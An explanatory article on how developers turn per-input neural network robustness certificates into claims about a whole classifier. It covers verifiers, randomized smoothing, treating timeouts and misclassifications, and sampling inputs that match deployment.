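# Global robustness claims made by counting locally robust inputs

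## From a certificate for one input to a claim about the network

Neural network verification aims to prove properties of a network mathematically, whereas testing can only try examples. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output. Nearly all practical tools verify robustness for one input at a time. The people who approve or deploy a network need to know about the network as a whole, so developers repeat the check on many inputs, often hundreds or thousands, and report the share that passes. The claim this share can support depends on how they chose the inputs, how large a change they allowed, and how many failures they were willing to accept.

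Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel intensities of a photograph, computes a score for each class on a fixed list (car, airplane and so on) and outputs the class with the highest score. A change to the input too small for a person to notice can switch the class. An adversarial example is an input that is close to the original but gets a different class.

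Whether two inputs are "close" depends on the distance measure, so a radius is meaningful only if the measure is specified. If every pixel in a 28 by 28 image, with intensities between 0 and 1, is brightened by 0.03, the largest change to any single pixel, called the ℓ∞ distance, is 0.03. The Euclidean or ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the 784 squared changes, is 0.84. The sum of the changes (ℓ1) is 23.52, and the number of pixels that differ (ℓ0) is 784.

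The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change that the check covers. A network f is locally robust at an input x, at radius ε, if for every input x′

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

Any x′ that breaks this condition is an adversarial example for x.

Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has one numerical feature and was fitted with a standard software library to five training points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The fitted rule outputs class 1 when the feature is at least about 0.6946 and class 0 otherwise, so it classifies all five points correctly. At the input 0.4, the class changes only if the feature increases by about 0.2946 or more, so the classifier is locally robust there at ε = 0.1. It is not locally robust at 0.7 for the same ε, because 0.65 lies within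 0.1 of 0.7 and gets class 0. At 0.7 it is robust only for a radius of about 0.0054 or less.

### What a check on one input delivers

Nobody can read off the answer this way for a network with thousands of neurons. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, allows a formal method three results: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. A proof of local robustness at one input is a certificate. The tools differ in which of these results they can reach.

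An incomplete verifier computes a range that contains every output the network can produce inside the ball of radius ε, but the range may be wider than necessary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). A standard bounding method gives the range 0 to 3, although the true maximum is 2. If the class switched at an output of 2.5, the network would be robust over this region, but the verifier would fail to certify it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the term "false negatives" for robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify. The certificates an incomplete verifier does issue are as valid as any other verifier's, but an input without one may or may not be robust.

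A complete verifier decides the question either way, given enough time. One common technique is branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes for the local case. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem at one neuron, according to whether its input is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. In the two-input network a single split is enough. The output is 2x₁ where x₁ is larger than x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere, and neither can exceed 2. But each further split can double the number of cases, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice the user sets a time limit, and inputs that reach it stay undecided. Running the verifier repeatedly with different radii also locates the critical radius, the largest ε at which the network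 is still locally robust at the input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports locating it for 1,000 images of handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001.

An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but finding none is inconclusive, because the search may have been too weak. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats verification as a source of lower bounds on the tolerable perturbation and attacks as a source of upper bounds. The gap between the two can be large. For the training point 0.7, an attack that finds 0.6 shows only that the critical radius is below 0.1, and the true value is nearly twenty times smaller.

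Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019, certifies a new classifier built from the original network, and the certificate does not cover the original network on its own. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent class. If that class has a probability of at least p under the noise, the new classifier is locally robust within an ℓ2 radius equal to the noise's standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, which the user sets beforehand.

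### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

When inputs vary continuously, no classifier that uses more than one output class can be locally robust at every possible input, so this cannot serve as the definition of a robust network. Suppose an input in class A and another in class B are 10 apart, and the robustness radius ε is 0.1. Whatever class the midpoint has, at least one half of the line between the two inputs has ends in different classes. If we keep that half and repeat the process, after seven cuts the ends are 10/128, or about 0.08, apart and still differ in class, so neither is locally robust. The same argument works for any smaller positive ε, with more cuts.

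The cuts get closer and closer to the decision boundary, which *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the class. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) states that an input is robust at radius ε if the ball around it does not touch this boundary. Every classifier except a constant one has a boundary, and the inputs that fail form a band along it that widens as ε grows.

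Izza and Marques-Silva state this as a theorem for continuous features and extend it to discrete ones, where it holds when ε is at least the smallest possible step. To look for failures in practice, they gave Marabou, a complete verifier, two copies of the same network and used it to search for a pair of inputs within ε of each other that get different classes. It found one for three of five image networks, at radii down to 0.001 and in under a minute each time. On the other two, both convolutional, it reached the one-hour limit. Since good and bad networks both fail this requirement, a user can't learn anything about a particular network from its failure. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already called the requirement too strong for practical use.

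### Weaker claims that a network can meet

One fix still compares all pairs of nearby inputs but exempts those near the decision boundary. Either the network may abstain there, as in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), or the claim covers only confident predictions, as in the work of Athavale and colleagues. Such a proof leaves no gaps between inputs, but it takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to track two inputs through the network at once. Athavale and colleagues put the earlier state of the art at 15 ReLU neurons (ReLU is the max(0, ·) operation used above). Their own tool handles networks 500 neurons wide, or with six layers of 50, while local verifiers handle thousands of neurons.

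Another repair is to bound the change in the output instead of requiring the class to stay the same. In the version Fukuda and colleagues use, any two inputs within ε of each other must produce outputs that differ by at most δ. This suits a controller, such as adaptive cruise control, which should not brake hard in one situation and accelerate in a nearly identical one. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) presents a method for certifying such a bound over the entire input domain. The bound is less informative for classifiers because, as Izza and Marques-Silva object, a small change in the scores can switch the class. If the scores of two classes move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each changes by only 0.02, but the predicted class is different.

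The remaining option is to accept that some inputs fail and to count the ones that pass. *Cascading Robustness Verification* defines the robustness of a network over a dataset in just this way, as the number of certifiably robust inputs divided by the number of inputs. The one-feature classifier shows how the count behaves. Suppose that the inputs it will meet are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failing band then has a width of 2ε, and the two shares are easy to work out:

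| Radius ε | Training points that pass | Share of all inputs that is locally robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 of 5 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 40% |

At ε = 0.1, the estimate from the five training points happens to be correct. At 0.3, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure is 40%. At 0.005, none of the five points fails, although some other inputs do.

To support a claim about the whole network, a count of locally robust inputs needs a rule for generalizing from the checked inputs to the rest. Mangal and colleagues criticized the ad hoc choice of inputs for local checks and proposed that robustness should hold with at least a stated probability over the distribution of real inputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, restrict the claim to meaningful inputs, which they describe with a probabilistic program, and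 verify it statistically. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, run a local check on each input in a random sample and derive a guarantee for the whole distribution. The required sample size does not depend on the input dimension or the number of classes, which makes counting practical for networks where a proof over all pairs of inputs is far from feasible.

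### One name for several properties

The literature uses "global robustness" for several different properties, and Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition in their survey. The definitions they list include bounded output change, abstention, statistics of the critical radius over many inputs, and a bound for each class rather than each input, which *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* defines it as the probability that the classifier is robust when both the input and the perturbation are random.

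The probability that a random input keeps its class under a random perturbation is easy to confuse with the share of inputs that are locally robust, but the first can be close to 100% when the second is zero. Suppose that around every input, one perturbation in a thousand changes the class. A random input then keeps its class under a random perturbation 99.9% of the time, but no input is locally robust, because the ball around each one contains an adversarial example.

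ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 distinguishes local from global robustness more strictly. A local property refers to a sample input from the test dataset, for example that every rotation of a given car image by up to 5 degrees still gets the class "car". The standard lists as a drawback that this guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. Global properties hold deterministically over all possible inputs. Developers can specify them more easily when each feature has a meaning and a valid range, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the features are pixels. The criterion for stability, the standard's term for an output that stays the same, must also hold over a domain and not just on a training or validation set.

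The share of inputs certified as locally robust is neither a local nor a global guarantee in the ISO/IEC sense. It extends to inputs that were not checked, which no local guarantee does, and it lacks the determinism required of a global guarantee. A developer who certifies 97% of a test set and reports "global robustness" is not using the term as ISO/IEC define it.

### The objection to inferring anything from local checks

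Izza and Marques-Silva go further and reject the inference itself. They argue that every non-constant classifier has inputs at which it is not locally robust. If the sample contains one of them, the check predictably fails. If it contains none, the evaluator wrongly declares the network robust. They direct this argument at VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition that has run since 2020, whose organizers draw inputs at random from existing datasets. In the one-feature example, an evaluator who checks the training points will declare the classifier robust at every ε below 0.0054, but the classifier is not locally robust at the input 0.6946 for any ε. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves a related point. If a classifier behaves well on a finite list of inputs, altering it at two neighboring inputs outside the list can make it fail to be globally robust without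 changing its results on the list.

This argument refutes the claim that a network is locally robust everywhere. It does not refute the claim that 99% of inputs are locally robust, which allows for some failures. Individual certificates also remain valid, so when a verifier in the competition proves robustness at one image, the result still holds for that image. The companion argument, that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-constant classifier at all, depends on one fixed ε for all inputs. However, the definition taken from Cohen and colleagues requires only a constant prediction within "some set around x", and such a set can shrink as x nears the boundary.

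Part of the objection still holds. Izza and Marques-Silva grant that methods which assume an input distribution can give probabilistic guarantees, but they point out that the user must trust both that the assumed distribution matches the inputs the network will meet and that the sampling is rigorous. Unlikely inputs remain possible too. The two authors also reject limiting the claim to the test set, since a learned model is meant to handle inputs outside it. Checking more inputs from the same dataset does not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution.

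### The form of the statement

A claim that withstands the dilemma has to say how much failure it allows, among which inputs, and how sure the evaluator is. It reads:

> Over population P, at least a share 1−σ of inputs is locally robust at radius ε, with statistical confidence 1−α.

Every slot is a choice that someone has to make, and no verifier makes it for them.

The population P consists of the inputs the claim is about, together with their probabilities. For the one-feature classifier, P was the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely. If most inputs had fallen near 0.7, the same classifier would have scored far worse.

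A network passes if the share of robust inputs is at least 1−σ, where σ is the proportion of non-robust inputs that the user will tolerate. Whether an input counts as robust depends on the radius ε and its distance measure, so the result depends on both thresholds, σ and ε. With σ at 5%, the one-feature classifier passes at ε = 0.005, where 99% of inputs are robust, and fails at ε = 0.1, where 80% are.

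The statistical confidence 1−α describes the sampling procedure and is unrelated to the scores the network computes. At α = 0.05, an evaluator who repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples would reach a true statement at least 95 times in 100. The claim includes a confidence level because a sample can pass by chance. At ε = 0.005, one input in a hundred in the even population is not robust, but five inputs drawn at random would all pass about 95% of the time.

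To count locally robust inputs, an evaluator also has to decide which kind of certificate qualifies, how to treat inputs on which the verifier ran out of time, and whether to count an input when the network predicts the same wrong class throughout the tested neighborhood.

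## Deciding what counts as a robust input

How misclassified and undecided inputs are treated can change both the numerator and the denominator of the share of inputs that pass. In the worked example below, these choices move the result from 70.0% to 85.4% for the same network and measurements.

### The same class or the right class

A network that labels a photograph of a truck "car", and still does so after every change within ε, is locally robust at that photograph. Most published counts also require the class to be correct. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both require every input in the ball to get the true label. For smoothed classifiers, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority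 Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) also measures failure against the true label. Under this requirement, a misclassified input fails without any search, because the ball includes the unperturbed input. The resulting figure is robust accuracy, the proportion of inputs that are both correctly classified and locally robust. Papers usually call it certified or verified accuracy when it is based on certificates.

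A classifier that always outputs the same class has a robust share of 100% at every radius, but its robust accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally frequent classes. A high robust share therefore doesn't show that a network classifies accurately, and a low robust accuracy may come from ordinary errors rather than from sensitivity to small changes.

Some evaluators separate robustness from accuracy by leaving misclassified inputs out of the count. Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for 12 classifiers of handwritten digits in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and kept for each network only the images it classified correctly. Each network therefore has its own denominator. Test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%, so many images that counted for the most accurate network could be left out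 for the least accurate one. This can reverse a ranking. For example, a network that is right on 95% of inputs, and both right and robust on 76%, would score 80% by this rule, lower than the 90% scored by a network that is right on 70% and both right and robust on 63%.

Robust accuracy equals plain accuracy multiplied by the proportion of correctly classified inputs that are robust, so a reader given both accuracies can calculate that proportion. Reporting both is also useful because training for certifiability usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and the developer chooses how much to give up. Kaulen and colleagues object to judging a training method by one such compromise and compare methods over the whole range of compromises.

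### Certificates give a lower bound and attacks an upper bound

An input with a valid certificate is robust, so the number of certified inputs is a lower bound on the number of robust inputs. An input with a counterexample is not robust, so the number of inputs that the attack failed to break is an upper bound. Some inputs may have neither a certificate nor a counterexample, and the two bounds alone do not determine how many of these are robust.

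Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, report both figures for nine image classifiers, using the first 200 test images and ℓ2 perturbations. They compare several verifiers, including β-CROWN, an established tool that combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and their own SDP-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds for ℓ2 balls. The upper bound comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The figures for four of the networks are:

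| Network | Radius ε (ℓ2) | Certified by β-CROWN | Certified by SDP-CROWN | Correct and not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLarge, digits | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CNN-B, photographs | 24/255 | 3% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CNN-C, photographs | 24/255 | 35.5% | 42.5% | 47% |
| ConvLarge, photographs | 8/255 | 5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

An evaluator with only β-CROWN would have no evidence that the digit network is robust anywhere, although at least 79.5% of the images pass. The evaluator would also rank CNN-C far above CNN-B, even though CNN-B is correct and robust on at least 49.5% of the images and CNN-C on at most 47%. A certified share therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a comparison between two networks is safe only when the lower bound of one exceeds the upper bound of the other.

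β-CROWN does so badly here because bound propagation replaces the ℓ2 ball with a box that contains it. With n input values, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball. For a color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. Training matters as well. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to limit how strongly the output can react to the input, which makes proofs easier. Melis and colleagues note that networks trained on adversarial examples often withstand attacks well but are hard to certify, so a certified share can understate their robustness considerably.

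On a small digit network, SDP-CROWN certified 65 of the 200 images and the attack left 108 unbroken. A much slower method, which took about 0.3 hours per image, certified 106, so at least 41 of the 43 images that SDP-CROWN had not certified and the attack had not broken were robust. Chiu and colleagues could not run the slower method on the other eight networks. In other cases, the upper bound from the attack is too high. This would be true of PGD on some problems in SoundnessBench, a set from the neural network verification competition described earlier, because they contain counterexamples that the designers hid from attacks such as PGD.

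### Four percentages from the same 1,000 inputs

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 inputs. The network classifies 950 of them correctly. Of those, the verifier certifies 700, finds a counterexample for 120 and times out on 130. At least four percentages could appear in a report:

| Reported figure | Calculation | Claim it supports about these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 700 / 1,000 | At least 70.0% are correctly classified and robust. |
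| 73.7% | 700 / 950 | At least 73.7% of the correctly classified inputs are robust. |
| 83.0% | (700 + 130) / 1,000 | At most 83.0% are correctly classified and robust. |
| 85.4% | 700 / (700 + 120) | Of the correctly classified inputs that the verifier decided, 85.4% are robust. |

Only 70.0% and 73.7% are guarantees. The 83.0% figure counts every timeout as a pass, though nobody has shown that those inputs are robust. It is a valid upper bound, but reporting it as "83% robust" presents it as a proven result. The 85.4% figure is exact, but it covers only inputs that the verifier decided within its time limit, and nobody can identify those before running it. A deployed network will also receive inputs that the verifier cannot decide in that time.

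Of the 950 correctly classified inputs, between 73.7% and 87.4% are robust. The proportion is 85.4% only if 111 of the 130 inputs that timed out are robust. If half of them are, it is 80.5%. The difference can determine whether a network passes. If the required proportion is 80%, the network fails at 70.0% or 73.7% and passes at 83.0% or 85.4%.

The general claim in the previous section is about the robust share, which counts stable predictions whether or not they are correct. For that claim, 70.0% is still a lower bound, but the upper bound rises to 88.0%, because the network may give a stable wrong answer on any of the 50 misclassified inputs. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to run the verifier on those inputs too, with the predicted class in place of the true label. These figures describe only the 1,000 inputs, so a claim about the population also has to allow for sampling error.

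### Why leaving out timeouts biases the result

Dropping the timeouts can bias the result because they aren't a random selection of the inputs. A verifier tends to finish quickly when the decision boundary is far from the input, because loose bounds are enough for a proof, and when the boundary is so close that a simple attack succeeds. The slow cases are mostly inputs whose critical radius is close to ε, where reaching either answer can take many splits. These hard inputs are likely to be more evenly divided between robust and non-robust than the easy ones. When most of the decided inputs are robust, as in the example, leaving out the hard ones will usually make the network look more robust.

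The bias also lets an evaluator report a higher figure by doing less work. Suppose a shorter time limit turns 20 of the 700 certificates and 40 of the 120 counterexamples into timeouts. The certified share of all inputs falls from 70.0% to 68.0%, as it should when the evaluator has proved less, but the certified share of decided inputs rises from 85.4% to 89.5%.

Timeouts are common enough to affect current results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for six classifiers that they describe as state of the art in certified robustness. Each was checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. The distance measure is ℓ∞, and a radius of 2/255 lets every color value change by 2 of its 255 steps. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard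 collections of small photographs. The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures:

| Network, dataset and radius | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Certified or timed out | Certified, of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% | 70.7% |
| Wide CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% | 70.4% |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% | 36.0% |
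| Wide CNN-7, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% | 29.5% |

At 2/255, CNN-7 has almost six points more certified accuracy than its wider variant. Without the timeouts, the two look practically equal. Neither comparison shows which network is more robust, because the wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, a range that contains all the possible values for CNN-7. At 8/255, the verifier decided nearly every image, so CNN-7's robust accuracy on these images is known to within 1.34 points.

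Dropping timeouts has little effect on the reported share of robust cases when timeouts are rare. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of subnetworks that reproduce a network's behavior, reports robustness only for cases that the verifier decided, with a limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In its main results, this excluded 1% of cases for handwritten digits and 5% for TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing task. These exclusions can shift the robust share by at most one and five percentage points, respectively.

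Bosman and colleagues handle timeouts conservatively. They test a series of radii at each input, and if the verifier fails to decide some of them, they record the largest radius at which it has proved robustness. This affected 61 of their 2,301 network-image pairs. Counting every undecided input as not certified applies the same principle at a single radius, and the certified share follows this rule from here on. The rule can understate a network's robustness, but it never counts an input as certified without a proof.

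### Certificates that can be wrong

The lower bound holds only if the certificates are correct. A formal verifier usually models a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. The verifier may also contain bugs. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), one complete verifier wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy in tests on networks with a hidden backdoor. VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout or "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

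Counterexamples have a similar problem, because earlier editions of the competition accepted ones that violated the specification only within a numerical tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not overturn another tool's proof.

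Randomized smoothing has a chance of error by design. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, a small pilot sample of noisy copies identifies the most frequent class, and a larger sample then gives a lower confidence bound on the probability of that class. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual size of the larger sample at 10,000 to 100,000 copies per input. The lower bound replaces p in the radius formula given earlier. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, as does the version for groups of networks in *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026). An input counts as uncertified if the procedure abstains or the radius is smaller than ε.

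Let β be the probability, fixed in advance, that the lower bound at one input is too high. (Papers often write α for it, but here α refers to the sampling of inputs.) Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and β is 0.1%. The lower bound is then about 0.890 instead of 0.9, and the certified radius is 0.61 instead of 0.64. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.9993 and the radius 1.60. If ε is larger than that radius, this input cannot be certified without more copies or stronger noise, however robust it is.

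Suppose that smoothing certifies 700 of 1,000 inputs with the right class. At β = 0.1%, the expected number of false certificates is at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Smoothing draws the noise separately for each input, so the probability of more than four false certificates is below 0.4%. The evaluator can therefore claim, with 99.6% confidence, that at least 696 of the inputs, or 69.6%, are correctly classified and robust. At β = 5%, the same calculation allows up to 50 false certificates on average, so the 700 certificates support a much weaker claim. The actual number of false certificates will usually be smaller, because only a non-robust input can receive one.

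Claiming that all 700 certificates are correct requires a much smaller β. Setting β for each input to 0.1% divided by the 1,000 inputs, or one in a million, keeps the probability of any false certificate to at most 0.1%. The radius shrinks only slightly, from 0.61 to about 0.60 for the input with 9,000 agreeing copies.

The stated β covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples. Lin and colleagues speed up certification by approximating how noise affects the network's outputs and sampling from the approximation, which requires far fewer runs of the network. They offer a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, but they compute the confidence bound from samples of the approximation. An evaluator who counts these certificates therefore also relies on the approximation being accurate at every input.

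## Choosing inputs that represent deployment

A certified share describes the inputs an evaluator checked. It supports a claim about other inputs only if the evaluator names the population and draws the checked inputs from it in a known way. Suppose a network is locally robust at 840 of 1,000 images. Someone who picks 200 of the 1,000 by hand can report any share from 20% to 100% using only valid certificates.

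As Mangal and colleagues point out, evaluators usually choose inputs ad hoc because no principle tells them which ones to check.

### Every possible input or the inputs in use

One definition of global robustness is the fraction of locally robust inputs among all inputs the network can accept. An evaluator can apply it without data about how the system is used, and it can be a reasonable choice for a network with a few meaningful features. In the one-feature classifier, the population was every number from 0 to 1, all equally likely.

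For images, this population consists almost entirely of meaningless inputs. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Setting every pixel at random almost always produces what looks like television static. Recognizable digits are so rare among these images that their robustness has no visible effect on the robust share. A network that gives all static the same class, even after small changes, could reach a robust share near 100% without being robust at a single digit. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make a similar point about small regions of the input space, few of which contain physically plausible images and fewer still images that can occur in a given application.

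The alternative is to count the inputs the system will receive in use, weighting each by its probability. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the probability that a given input is the next one to arrive. The profile depends on the application, so the same digit classifier has different profiles when it reads postcodes and when it reads bank checks.

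Mangal and colleagues expect that the profile usually won't be known exactly. They suggest proving robustness for some standard distribution instead, which they think still yields useful information. But such a proof holds only for that distribution, so anyone applying it to a product first has to argue that the real inputs are distributed similarly.

### What each way of drawing inputs allows

In simple random sampling, the evaluator draws each input independently, with the probability it has in the population. The share of the sample that the verifier certifies then estimates, without systematic error, the share of the population it would certify. Chance error remains, but the evaluator can calculate how large it is likely to be.

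The full population of deployment inputs is hard to access. Recordings from the system in use, or from a predecessor, are the closest substitute. They need labels only if the claim is about robust accuracy.

A random draw from a test set supports a claim about the test set. To extend the claim to deployment, the evaluator must assume that the test set has the same mix of inputs as deployment. Dong and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails for training data, because developers tend to balance the data across categories so that the network performs well in each one.

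In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the population into groups, such as classes or weather conditions, and draw inputs at random from each. They estimate the share of locally robust inputs in each group, then average these shares, weighted by how common each group is in deployment. They can then examine a rare condition closely without giving it too much influence on the total. The method requires knowing the weights and sampling at random within every group.

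Many evaluators instead use a fixed subset, such as the first 100 images in a file or every 20th image. This selection isn't random, so a confidence level has no basis unless the order of the file is unrelated to robustness. If the file is sorted by class, with 1,000 images in each, the first 500 images all belong to the same class. Taking every 20th image works better because it gives 50 images per class. A regular step can still go wrong when the file has a repeating pattern. For example, if each scene appears in ten lighting conditions, always in the same order, every 20th image has the same lighting. A fixed subset does let two research groups check the same images and compare their networks image by image.

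Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a network that is robust at one frame is likely to be robust at the next. A thousand frames from ten drives may therefore contain little more information than ten independent images. Shuffling the frames before sampling does not help, because the sample still covers only ten drives. The evaluator has to draw drives at random and count each drive, rather than each frame, as one observation when calculating statistical confidence.

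Engineers also deliberately collect hard cases, such as images taken in fog or inputs on which an earlier version failed. These are good for finding weaknesses, but the share that passes does not estimate the robust share of the population unless the evaluator knows how strongly the selection favored each kind of input and corrects for it. If the ratio of foggy images to other images is ten times as high in the sample as in deployment, each foggy image should count one tenth as much as any other image. This correction is the basis of importance sampling, which Mangal and colleagues use in their algorithm to estimate the probability of rare violations. For estimating ordinary accuracy, Zhao and colleagues point to a sampling method by Guerriero and colleagues that exposes many misclassifications and still gives an unbiased estimate.

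### One network in three deployments

Suppose a classifier is locally robust at 90% of the images it receives by day and 60% of those it receives by night. The robust share of the whole population is

robust share = (proportion by day × 90%) + (proportion by night × 60%).

The evaluator has tested equal numbers of day and night images, and two customers want to use the network:

| Inputs | By day | By night | Robust share |
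|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's sample | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| First customer | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Second customer | 30% | 70% | 69% |

The measurements are the same in every row. If the required share is 80%, the network passes for the first customer and fails for the second, but it would fail for both under the evaluator's unweighted figure. The network meets the requirement when at least two thirds of the inputs arrive by day.

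An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of day and night inputs can report the two figures separately and let each customer weight them. The robust share is at least 60% for any mix, as long as the inputs within each group resemble those in the sample. Weighting cannot correct for differences between sampled and deployed inputs within a group. For example, if all the night images come from lit streets, the 60% does not apply to unlit roads.

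### Differences between classes

The same calculation applies to classes. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes, so an average over the dataset gives airplanes, cats and trucks equal weight, but a roadside camera records many trucks and very few airplanes.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, estimated robustness separately for each class of CIFAR-10. They took 100 images per class and kept those the network classified correctly. Around each one they sampled random perturbations of up to 0.04 in ℓ∞ distance, and estimated how likely the network's scores were to stay within a set limit. The robustness score for a class is the average of these probabilities, not a count of locally robust images. It ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, so the estimated failure rate for cats and ships (0.48%) was about five times the rate for airplanes (0.09%).

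The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the factor of five suggests. For the airplane class, Levy and colleagues used pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, and expected a high score because the same type appears in the training data. The choice of pictures may explain part of the gap. Their statistical guarantee also allows an error of five percentage points, while the best and worst classes are only 0.39 points apart. The guarantee shows that every class scores high under this measure if the pictures are representative, but it does not establish which class is the most robust.

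Separate figures for each class matter most when some errors are worse than others. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is a safety problem and reading green as red mainly affects performance. If both colors are equally common, an overall robust share of 85% could mean 85% for each, or 95% for green and 75% for red. Only the first case would meet a requirement of 80% for red lights.

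### The subsets that papers and competitions use

For randomized smoothing, computing time largely determines the sample size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the full test set of CIFAR-10 but only 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, those 500 images require 50 million runs of the network. Cohen et al. call the result "approximate certified accuracy", partly because it comes from a subsample.

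Later papers use similar numbers of images but select them differently. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also covers all of CIFAR-10 and draws its 500 ImageNet images at random, whereas *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) takes every 100th image of the validation set. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses every 100th ImageNet image and every 20th CIFAR-10 image. It cites the protocol of Cohen and colleagues for both, although they report certifying all of CIFAR-10. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports results for 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, citing runtime. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet.

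Attacks take less compute than certificates, so evaluators can test more images with them. *AttackBench* (2024) uses the entire CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 random ImageNet images.

A random subset of this kind supports a claim about the dataset it came from, which is usually enough for comparing two certification methods. It is too small for other purposes, such as finding differences between classes, because 500 ImageNet images average only one image for every two classes. A product developer also has to show that the dataset resembles the product's inputs.

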